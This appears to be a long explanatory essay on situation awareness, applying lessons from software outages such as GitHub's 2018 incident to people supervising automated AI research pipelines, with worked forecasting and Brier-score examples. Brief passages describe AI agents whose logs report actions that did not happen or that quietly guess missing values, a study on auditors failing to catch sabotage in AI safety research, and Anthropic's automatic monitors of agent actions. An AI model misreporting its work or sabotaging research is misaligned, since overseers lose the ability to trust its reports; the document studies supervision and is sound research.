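One of the incidents began when engineers who wanted to build a single test server changed the installation instructions to fetch the newest version of Apache, a program that serves web pages. An automatic updater that ran every ten minutes found the new instructions and began applying them to several hundred other servers, where the new version would not start. The engineers had believed that installing one server could not affect the rest. Some of their monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so they lost part of their view of the system as it deteriorated.

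The updates were staggered, so the team had to project how many more servers they could lose while they looked for the cause. Their mental model lacked a fact they needed for this projection. The review after the incident found that the updater was broken on a few servers, so those servers kept the old version and kept the site running.

The claim that people see only representations hardly needs evidence, because it follows from how people use computers. It's also true of much of a nuclear control room, but a plant's pipes change far less often than software does. The claim that engineers' models are partial and outdated is plausible but less well tested, because the companies chose the incidents and nobody measured what each engineer believed at the time.

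### Following one outage at GitHub

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) gives enough detail to follow responders through all three levels. GitHub, which stores code for software developers, kept copies of its databases on both coasts of the United States. The primary copies, which accept changes, were in the east. If a primary became unreachable, a program called Orchestrator could make another copy the primary.

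| Time (UTC) | Event | What responders knew |
|---|---|---|
| 22:52 | Maintenance cuts a connection for 43 seconds, and Orchestrator moves the primaries to the west | Nothing yet |
| 22:54 | Monitoring raises alerts | Perception: many things are failing |
| 23:02 | Engineers query Orchestrator and find only western servers listed | Perception: the databases are in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:13 | GitHub calls in more database engineers | Comprehension: the problem affects several groups of databases |
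| 00:05 | Engineers begin planning to restore from backups | Projection: restoring the data will take hours |
| 06:51 | The status page predicts recovery in two hours | Projection: wrong |
| 13:15 | Copies of the databases are falling further behind | Comprehension: the forecast has failed |
| 16:24 | The copies have caught up, and the primaries return to their original arrangement | |

Perception took two to ten minutes. Comprehension took longer because engineers had to work out how the databases' contents differed as well as how they were arranged. The eastern databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the western ones. By the time engineers were working out a repair, the western databases had accepted nearly forty minutes of new changes, so the engineers couldn't simply switch back. They correctly projected that programs in the east would be too slow with databases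 across the country. They chose to protect the data even though the site would be unusable for many people.

The two-hour forecast went wrong because engineers extended a current trend too far, like the hospital staff in the bone cement case. They measured how fast the copies were catching up and drew a straight line. But the time a copy needs is

backlog / (processing rate − rate of new changes).

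If a database copy had a backlog of 360,000 changes, processed 150 a second and received 100 new ones a second, it would catch up in two hours. If users waking up in Europe and America raised the inflow to 140 a second, it would need ten hours, and above 150 it would never catch up. These rates are invented, but GitHub did blame morning traffic for its delay. Its copies took about nine and a half hours to catch up, and engineers had to add more of them to share the load. Traffic rises every working morning, so the engineers could have foreseen the slowdown without new data.

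Orchestrator's original action may have been predictable, since it behaved as GitHub had configured it, and GitHub knew that Orchestrator could create arrangements the company's other software couldn't support. But nobody had worked out what those rules would do in a break of this size, which the company had never seen. Afterwards, GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases across regions, and to cause more failures deliberately as tests.

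The timeline is the company's own account from nine days later. Its times show when the team acted or agreed on something, but an individual engineer may have understood the problem earlier or later than the rest.

More recent outages followed a similar course. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two automatic processes interfered with each other in October 2025 and deleted the addresses of a major database service. In November, a faulty configuration file spread automatically through Cloudflare's network (Cloudflare, 2025). Responders suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, and partly because the company's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down too. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, automatic redistribution of traffic spread an overload from server to server. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises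 for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* puts the start at 16:20 UTC. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that by 19:20 the company had ruled out a traffic spike as the cause.

| Outage | Time to a correct diagnosis | What then held up recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 minutes | A system that manages servers collapsed under its backlog |
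| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 2 hours | Waiting logins overwhelmed the control panel |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Up to 3 hours | Waiting traffic disabled servers as they returned |

In each case, as at GitHub, work that had piled up during the failure slowed the recovery. AWS had no established procedure for the collapse, which suggests that its engineers had not expected it. Four outages serious enough for detailed public accounts are a small and unusual sample, but it seems responders should try to predict the backlog before they switch a service back on.

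Sharing what each person knows can be as hard as finding it out. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, citing a Reuters report on internal memos, says Microsoft's engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats. They struggled to keep a clear picture because diagnostic information was scattered across several tracking systems. Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help analyse this information.

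## Whether the concept fits slow-moving research

GitHub's engineers worked on their outage for most of a day, but a research programme can last for years. Endsley's definition refers to a volume of space and the near future. These terms suit an aircraft, but it is less obvious what the volume of space would be for a study of training data, or how far ahead the near future would extend.

One sensible way to set the period is by how long the supervisor's decisions take to have an effect. A plant operator whose valve changes a temperature in ten minutes has to think at least ten minutes ahead, and a researcher who approves a week of training runs has to think a week ahead. The volume can include whatever affects those runs, such as the datasets, the code and the machines they share. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, avoids the difficulty by setting no volume or period in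 its definition, which refers instead to how the environment may change and what the outcomes will be for one's mission.

The definition can therefore stretch to cover research, but it may not be useful there, because research differs in several ways from the work for which Endsley and others developed the concept.

| Condition | Cockpit | Control room | Research programme run by people |
|---|---|---|---|
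| Pace | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Days to months |
| Goals | Stable for the whole flight | Stable for years | Change with the findings |
| Records | Little time to consult them in flight | Trend displays and alarm lists | Code, logs and notes that anyone can search |
| Time to reflect | Very little in an emergency | Often some | Plenty |
| Could anyone know the right projection? | Usually, by calculation | Usually, if the plant's state is known | Often not until the experiment ends |

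The difference in pace is probably the least important. Researchers have measured awareness in industrial plants that change slowly by asking about trends, and some research already moves fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that monitoring a large training run can require rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, which seems much like control-room work. A slow pace may even help. Wickens connects the distinction between working memory and long-term memory to how quickly a situation changes. Presumably a researcher has time to commit a slow situation to long-term memory, so the limits of working memory that constrain a pilot's projections should affect her less.

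Changing goals are a more serious obstacle, because analysts work out what a person needs to know from her goals. The researcher with the overnight pipeline began by asking whether filtering out duplicates improves accuracy. Once she notices that all six stopped runs used large models, she wants to know whether the comparison was fair. She now needs facts that an analyst might not have listed the day before, such as how the time limit affects each size of model. Analysts could still base their questions on goals that outlast a single finding, such as reaching a true conclusion within the budget.

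### When the facts are in a log

The complaint that SAGAT rewards memorising applies more to a researcher than to a pilot, because she can search the logs at her leisure. It is a good objection to questions about exact values, such as how many runs failed, but a weaker one to questions about what the values mean. She can read in the log that six runs stopped, but she has to work out for herself that the comparison is now unfair. She also has to suspect a problem before she looks for it, and she may not do so even with time to spare. Hospital staff went hours without comparing a syringe's label with the pump's display, and GitHub's engineers badly underestimated their recovery time despite having records of their own traffic. An experimenter could let the researcher consult the logs and ask her questions whose answers aren't recorded there.

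### Sensemaking or situation awareness?

Some researchers think another concept describes slow, puzzling work better. Gary Klein and his colleagues call it sensemaking, which they define as "the deliberate effort to understand events" (quoted in *Klein et al*, Matuschak's notes on their 2007 theory). A person starts with a frame, an explanation that defines what belongs to the situation, how its parts are related and which details she can ignore. She fits the data into the frame and adjusts the frame to fit the data. The effort usually begins when a surprise makes her doubt her frame.

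In the researcher's first frame, filtering improves the training data. The stopped runs don't quite fit. She can keep the frame by putting them down to bad luck, or replace it with one in which the two averages come from different mixtures of models. Under the new frame, the size of each stopped model matters, which she could ignore before. The crew at Three Mile Island kept their frame for over two hours by finding an innocent explanation for each sign of the leak. In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues judged that their data supported this account of how people keep or replace frames, and that the account was quite useful for military applications.

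In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley compares sensemaking with her own model and treats it as one of the processes by which people reach situation awareness, not as a rival. She argues that people usually understand a situation at once by recognising a pattern, and that driving or flying leaves no time for deliberation except in unusual cases. She also says that people use sensemaking to explain past events, whereas situation awareness is forward-looking.

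Her first point is sound, and Klein largely agrees with it. In 2006 he, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman described awareness as the knowledge a person achieves and sensemaking as the process of achieving it. Her second point is less convincing, because they also wrote that people make sense of events to anticipate where those events are heading.

Her argument about speed makes her model hard to apply to research. If people deliberate less in a cockpit because they have no time, they should deliberate much more in a laboratory, where they have plenty of time and fewer familiar patterns to recognise. Deliberation, which she treats as the exception, would be ordinary in research. A study of how researchers reach an understanding should therefore probably start from sensemaking.

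But sensemaking typically begins with a surprise, and a fluent report from an automated pipeline may contain none. If the report gives only the two averages, the researcher has no reason to doubt her frame and may never start the effort Klein describes. An observer would then have little reasoning to study, but could reveal the mistake by asking her what the averages represent. Measuring awareness as a state of knowledge is therefore still worthwhile, even in work that people mostly do by sensemaking.

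### Results that nobody knows in advance

An experiment is hardly worth running if everyone can foresee its result. A supervisor who expected filtering to help and was wrong may have reasoned well, so her failed prediction is much weaker evidence about her awareness than an air traffic controller's would be.

The objection applies to predictions about the result, but a supervisor also has to predict what the pipeline will do with it. If filtering appears to raise accuracy, the pipeline might test a stricter filter, repeat the comparison with other data or stop. Someone who understood how the pipeline plans could often predict its next step before the result came in.

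Even results are partly predictable. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. A supervisor can at least know which outcomes are likely and which would surprise her enough to stop the work.

### How automation changes the pace

Slow work gives people time to look things up and think, but AI agents reduce that time. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 the company had about 30,000 agents at a time doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform. It also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

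Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the estimate's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

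Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from 1% to 26% is large enough that Claude's role has probably grown, but the exact share deserves little weight.

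The monitoring figures give a better idea of the pace. According to Mint, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

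The monitors are meant to catch threats. A pipeline that runs overnight improving a misleading average poses none, so they would probably not stop it. The figures describe how Anthropic monitors for dangerous behaviour, but they don't measure whether anyone understands where the research is going.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Even experts with good access to a research programme's records can find it hard to agree on what the records mean.

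OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came into wider use over the same period, but the company notes that its computing power also grew a great deal.

Automation could make supervision easier or harder. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They expect agents to free researchers from routine work and leave far more detailed records than people do. But agents also produce more experiments, code and decisions to review per hour, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent was working on its own for longer, so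 a person may have more to catch up on when she checks its work.

### Fast runs and slow changes of direction

A research programme has a fast inner loop, in which people or agents write, run and debug code, and a slow outer loop, in which someone interprets the results and decides what to study next. Agents have mainly sped up the inner loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set its direction.

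The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and relates this to Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research cycle takes ten working days, eight for coding and running experiments and two for a person to interpret the results and choose a direction. If agents do the coding and experiments forty times faster, that work takes 0.2 days. The whole cycle then takes 2.2 days, which is only about 4.5 times faster, and the person's work takes up 91% of it instead of 20%.

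She still has two days to think, and the usual objections to applying situation awareness to research still have some force. But the computers are idle for most of the cycle, so her employer has a strong reason to let the pipeline choose the next direction too. If it also chooses forty times faster, work that took ten eight-hour days would take two hours. The outer loop would then run at the pace of a control room, and the supervisor would have to keep up with changes of direction that she used to make herself.

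### How often one supervisor must look

Senders' rule for watching dials gives a rough idea of how often a researcher would have to look at the pipeline to keep up. Suppose the pipeline alternates every two hours between testing filters and testing new mixtures of text. A full cycle takes four hours, so the bandwidth *W* is 0.25 cycles per hour. Under the rule, the researcher has to look 2*W* times an hour, or once every two hours. That means about seven looks between leaving at six in the evening and returning at eight in the morning.

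If she looks less often, she may see a pattern that isn't there. The pipeline completes exactly six cycles a day, so if she checks only at 8 a.m. each day, she might find it testing filters every time and conclude that it never does anything else. The log records every change, so she could correct her mistake by reading it, but by then eleven of the day's twelve stretches of work are over, and she can change only what comes next.

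Even if she looked every two hours, she could be almost two hours behind. If she wants at least half of each stretch left to intervene, she has to look every hour. If each look takes twenty minutes, she can follow three pipelines and do nothing else. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents worked in pipelines of ten, all changing direction this often, Anthropic would need a thousand people on duty around the clock. This example shows how quickly the demand for attention grows. It isn't an estimate of Anthropic's needs, because the group size is invented and most of the agents probably never choose a research direction.

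The rule assumes that the supervisor can't predict what happens between looks. If she knows that the pipeline switches to text mixtures after two filters in a row fail to help, she can work out most of its changes from the results and save her attention for the ones she can't. The pipeline could also pause for her approval before it changes direction, but someone would have to define what counts as a change. If the filter became slightly stricter each night, the adjustments might never count, even if the pipeline was discarding most of the data after a month.

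## Measuring projection by asking supervisors to predict

A supervisor who can predict most of her pipeline's changes of direction can safely look at it less often, but she may overestimate how well she predicts. She can test this by writing down her predictions before the pipeline acts and checking them afterwards. The method resembles SAGAT's projection probes, except that she gives probabilities.

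### Two kinds of prediction

The researcher with the overnight pipeline may be good at predicting what the system will do next but poor at predicting how an experiment will turn out, or the reverse. She might know that the pipeline will test a stricter filter if accuracy rises by at least half a point, but not know whether it will rise. A colleague who has studied training data for years might foresee the result without knowing how the pipeline selects its next experiment.

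It is easy to confuse the two because the pipeline's next step often depends on the result. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that accuracy will rise by half a point. She is 90% sure that the pipeline will then test a stricter filter, and gives this a 10% chance otherwise. Before the result arrives, her forecast of a stricter filter should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

That sounds like a guess, although she knows the pipeline's rules well. An investigator could reveal what she knows by asking after the result is in, or by asking for a separate forecast for each possible result. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes an adaptation of SAGAT that includes such questions. People had to predict a robot's next action, what it would do if its inputs changed, and which inputs would produce an action they wanted.

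When a result is as uncertain as a coin toss, a supervisor who gives it a 50% chance understands it better than one who gives it 90% and happens to be right. In *SciPredict* (2026), a study of experiments in the natural sciences, experts predicted only about 20% of outcomes correctly. But they were right about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and 5% on those they considered least predictable. Being able to tell which outcomes are predictable would help a supervisor decide which results to wait for before making plans.

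### From a pause to a score

An investigator could test a supervisor's predictions in five steps:

1. Pause the system at a decision point, for example when a batch of runs has finished but the pipeline has not started the next one. Hide any display of its plans.
2. List the possible next states so that exactly one of them must occur, with "something else" as the last.
3. Ask the supervisor for the probability of each state. She can consult the logs, as she would at work.
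4. Let the system run without her help. If she would normally step in, run a copy instead.
5. Score her probabilities against what happened.

The usual score is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. For *N* events that either happen or don't,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. If a question has several possible answers, the investigator can treat each answer as a separate event.

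Skill is the improvement on a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. The table works through four invented forecasts by the researcher.

| Will the pipeline... | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| test a stricter filter next? | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| repeat the six stopped runs? | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
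| use its whole budget? | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| ask for her approval? | 0.4 | No | 0.16 |

The errors add up to 0.70, so her Brier score is 0.70/4, or 0.175. Her skill relative to constant forecasts of 0.5 is 1 − 0.175/0.25, or 0.30. Most of her error comes from the stopped runs, because she was fairly sure the pipeline would repeat them. An investigator would want to ask her why she expected that.

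The Brier score rewards honesty. If she believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, she should expect a squared error of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. She can't improve her expected score by exaggerating her confidence or by hedging.

Four forecasts are far too few to judge a supervisor. If the pipeline had repeated the stopped runs, her Brier score would have been 0.075 and her skill 0.70, though she would have known no more. An investigator would need dozens of forecasts from many decision points. Several questions about the same night also provide less information than their number suggests, because one misunderstanding could make all the answers wrong.

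### Comparison with an informed outsider

Beating a constant forecast of 0.5 is a low standard, because a pipeline that usually does the sensible thing is easy to predict for anyone who knows what that is. The researcher could score well by predicting that the pipeline will do what she would do, even if she had paid no attention to it for a month. Her forecasts would then fail when the pipeline did something foolish, which is when she most needs to foresee its actions.

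In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's answers. They designed the tests so that people could not succeed by giving the correct answer every time. In one test, they showed people an example with the correct answer and the model's answer, changed the example slightly, and asked what the model would answer now.

Such questions are harder to design for a research pipeline, but an investigator can put the supervisor's questions to an informed outsider as well. The outsider should be a researcher of similar experience who has read the pipeline's brief but has not supervised it. Suppose his forecasts for the four events are 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. His Brier score is 0.1625, slightly better than the supervisor's 0.175. Her skill relative to him is 1 − 0.175/0.1625, or about −0.08. She comfortably beat the constant forecasts,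 but her score is no evidence that supervising the pipeline had taught her how it behaves.

If the outsider reads only the brief, the comparison measures what the supervisor gained from everything that came after it, including the morning reports. If he also reads the latest report, it measures what she gained from following the pipeline over time. The second comparison is more demanding and probably more useful to an employer, who could give the reports to anyone competent if following the pipeline added nothing.

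### Predicting an agent's next action

The study closest to the five-step test used a simple strategy game. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 students with no training in AI to watch an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. At each of fourteen decision points, the agent had to attack something in one of four quadrants of a map. The students saw the map, predicted the target and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did, with or without an explanation.

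One group saw no explanation, a second saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each move, a third saw maps highlighting the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. Because the explanations came after each prediction, the students had to apply what they had learned to a new situation and could not read the answer from the explanation. Most experiments on transparent displays have not tested this ability.

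At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But their predictions were not consistently better, and no group got better at predicting over the fourteen decisions.

| Decision points | How well students predicted |
|---|---|
| Four easy ones | At least 75% were right without any explanation |
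| Two where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | 25% or fewer were right in every group |
| Three where explanations seemed to overwhelm people | Students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best |

At one of the hard points, the agent left a friendly base under threat and attacked a different enemy. About 77% of the students predicted this wrongly, mostly because they expected it to attack the nearby tank. Guessing among the four quadrants would be wrong 75% of the time, so their reasoning about the agent didn't help. Many seem to have assumed that it would protect its friends or finish off the weakest enemy, as they might have done themselves.

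Anderson and colleagues chose the decision points for variety, and the groupings in the table came from the results, so the groupings are better treated as suggestions than as findings. The gap between describing a system and predicting its behavior is more important. A supervisor's account of how her pipeline works may be good evidence of her general mental model but poor evidence that she can predict what it will do tonight.

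Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked a similar question about a language model, GPT-4. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a variation on that question. They made this prediction first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
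|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth's results for people hardly support their conclusion that explanations help people anticipate what the model will do. The improvement was about fifteen more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations also always came second, so people may have improved through practice.

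The rise in confidence is much larger and more worrying. Suppose a person is right 61% of the time and gives her predictions a probability of 0.6. Her expected Brier score is about 0.24. If an explanation raises her accuracy to 63% but her stated probability to 0.9, her expected score becomes about 0.31, which is worse than saying 0.5 every time. By counting only correct answers, an investigator would conclude that the explanation had helped her. (These probabilities are invented, since a rating of 4.38 out of 5 does not correspond to any particular probability.)

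The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, and badly when the question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that turned out not to matter. A pipeline's report might have the same effect if it explained at length why the pipeline chose a filter but not what would make it choose another.

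Scoring rules can also hide how sure people are. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), people made eight predictions about an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong one. Someone whose best guess has probability *q* of being correct can expect 2*q* points from guessing, so she should guess whenever *q* is above one half. Letting people admit ignorance is better than forcing them to guess, but this rule can't distinguish someone who is 55% sure from someone who is 95% sure.

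The choice of comparison group is just as important. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a test in which people predicted an agent's next strategic plan by choosing from a list of options. One example list had eight, such as building a barracks and then more workers. One group saw diagrams of causes and effects in the game. The other had no diagrams but could look back at earlier game states, which the first group could not. Any difference between the groups could therefore reflect the diagrams, the access to history or both. When a new display is tested, the supervisors who receive it should keep access to their old logs.

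These studies mostly concern a single next step or plan. To know where a pipeline is heading, a supervisor has to predict several steps in a row, and her errors accumulate. If she is right about each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, she will predict all five steps of a sequence correctly only 33% of the time. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people predicted five actions ahead after watching three complete examples of an agent's behaviour and the start of a fourth. An investigator could use a similar design for a pipeline and record how much the supervisor's skill declines with each step.

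### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known test of whether people can foresee results in AI research comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to get a language model past its safety training. The task was to say which method had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They had 1,585 human-checked pairs for testing and used another 6,000 to train a version of GPT-4.1, which they combined with a program that searched for earlier papers.

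They then recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the test pairs. Five experts considered each pair, and each expert spent about nine minutes on it.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by majority vote | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77% |

The experts did no better than chance, and they agreed with each other only a little more than random guessers would. An expert's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time. If five people guess at random, each will match the majority 69% of the time on average, partly because each person's own vote counts towards it. This suggests that the experts had no strong shared intuition about these pairs and were not all misled by the same idea.

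Wen and colleagues say that their system beat the experts by a large margin, but it answered 29 of 45 pairs correctly against the experts' 22, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The figure for the best experts is too high, because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same pairs on which they scored them. The comparison may understate the system's ability, because its answer counted as wrong unless it stayed the same when the order of the ideas was reversed. A system that guessed independently for each order would score only 25% under this rule.

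The result for all 1,585 pairs is much firmer and shows that the outcomes were partly predictable. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found something similar with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, where a fairly small model reached 77.1% accuracy after training on past comparisons. Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it was right on 21 of them (63.6%). This is encouraging because the system could not have seen these results, but the score could still be luck.

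The experts judged short summaries of other people's work. A supervisor who has followed a series of experiments might do considerably better, because she knows which ideas have already failed and how sensitive the results are to small changes. But familiarity may not help much, since Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that researchers predicted the results of six ordinary experiments poorly.

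Newer studies have asked models for more than a choice between two ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent models on 288 proposed changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as estimating taxi fares. Each model received the current program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Some runs failed, which left 269 changes to analyse.

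The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall in 82% of cases, and the worst did so in 69%. Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the size of the changes. On individual tasks, its *R*² ranged from 0.39 for identifying dog breeds to 0.94 for classifying abusive comments.

Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When the real change was one standard deviation, Opus 5.5 predicted only 0.61 standard deviations on average. But any sensible forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because she can't tell in advance which changes will be large. Someone who relies on a forecast needs to know how much change tends to follow a given prediction. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real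 change averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61), so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied more than 2,600 records of experiments on language models. They found that giving a model research knowledge could improve its ranking of possible experiments more than switching to another model or having it reason for longer. If the same is true of people, a supervisor who knows a programme's history has an advantage that a cleverer outsider could not easily match. However, both this study and that of Bansal and colleagues compared only models.

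### Allowing for results that nobody could predict

Two runs of the same experiment can give different scores because training involves random choices. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could have done. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated this limit for 1,173 experiments. TasteVal is a benchmark on which models design a series of experiments and a separate AI agent carries them out. In an additional test, models predicted each experiment's score from its description and the earlier results in the series.

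Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between earlier scores in the same series, so that errors in a volatile series counted for less. They compared the models with two simple forecasts, the last score and the best score so far. To estimate the unavoidable error, they repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each.

| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Same as the last score | 0.608 |
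| Same as the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Perfect knowledge of the average result | 0.211 |

A forecaster's share of the possible improvement is

(baseline's error − forecaster's error) / (baseline's error − unavoidable error).

By this measure, the models have closed about half the gap between the last score and perfect knowledge, which implies an error of about 0.41. They have closed about 43% of the gap when the baseline is the best score so far, which is harder to beat. The true share may be somewhat higher because the estimate of unavoidable error leaves out differences in how the agent might code the same experiment.

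Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask people to make these predictions, though they had recruited 24 experts for the main benchmark. In the transcripts they reviewed, the most successful experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. These experts could not have predicted the next score exactly, but they knew how far to trust it. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated a run to check its score.

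An investigator can make the same allowance when scoring a research supervisor. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of *q*, even the ideal forecast has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*). If filtering has a 60% chance of raising accuracy, the best expected score is 0.24, a skill of only 0.04 relative to constant forecasts of 0.5. A supervisor who shows almost no skill at predicting that result may therefore have known everything that could be known about it in advance.

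The limit for the pipeline's own behaviour may be very different. An investigator could estimate it by restarting the pipeline ten times from the same saved state, with the same results. If the pipeline tests a stricter filter in nine of the ten runs, a supervisor who understood it well would give that test a probability of 0.9 and could expect a score of about 0.09. A supervisor who gave it 0.5 would score 0.25, and chance in the experiments would not explain the difference.

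## What supervisors of AI agents notice, understand and foresee

In several studies published in 2026, researchers observed or interviewed people who supervise AI agents doing everyday work, such as looking up prices, writing software and running experiments. These studies provide much more evidence about what supervisors notice and understand than about what they foresee. None of the researchers asked a supervisor to predict an agent's next step and then scored the prediction.

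### Small errors in long records

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user and records its steps with explanations and screenshots. In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once.

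| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent usually did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent often guessed the price of a child's ticket |

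In the aquarium task, three of the six people missed a small assumption that changed the answer: the agent had failed six times to find the child's price and then estimated it. The three who noticed didn't reach the correct answer either. In the pizza task, the person read and believed a log that recorded an action that had not had its intended result. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading in much the same way.

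One person saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway, so not every wrong result was a failure of perception. The participants were new to Magentic-UI and had three tasks to follow, so experienced users might do better.

In the second study, people returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using one of three summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make a process look sensible while hiding a mistake in one of its steps.

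### Keeping track of several agents

Developers increasingly run several coding agents at once, often to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for one to finish. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who do this regularly. Three was the most common number of agents to run at a time. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance, although this made some windows too small to show fine detail.

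People most consistently missed agents' questions and errors, the moments when agents most urgently needed help. Some discovered only later that an agent had been waiting for an answer. When one person concentrated on a second agent, they could no longer remember, or even find, the instructions for the first.

A person supervising several coding agents can't read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those rates, three agents working continuously would write roughly 19 to 26 times faster than their supervisor could read. Much of that text may not matter, so the ratio doesn't measure how much she misses, but she has to choose what to read without knowing where the errors are.

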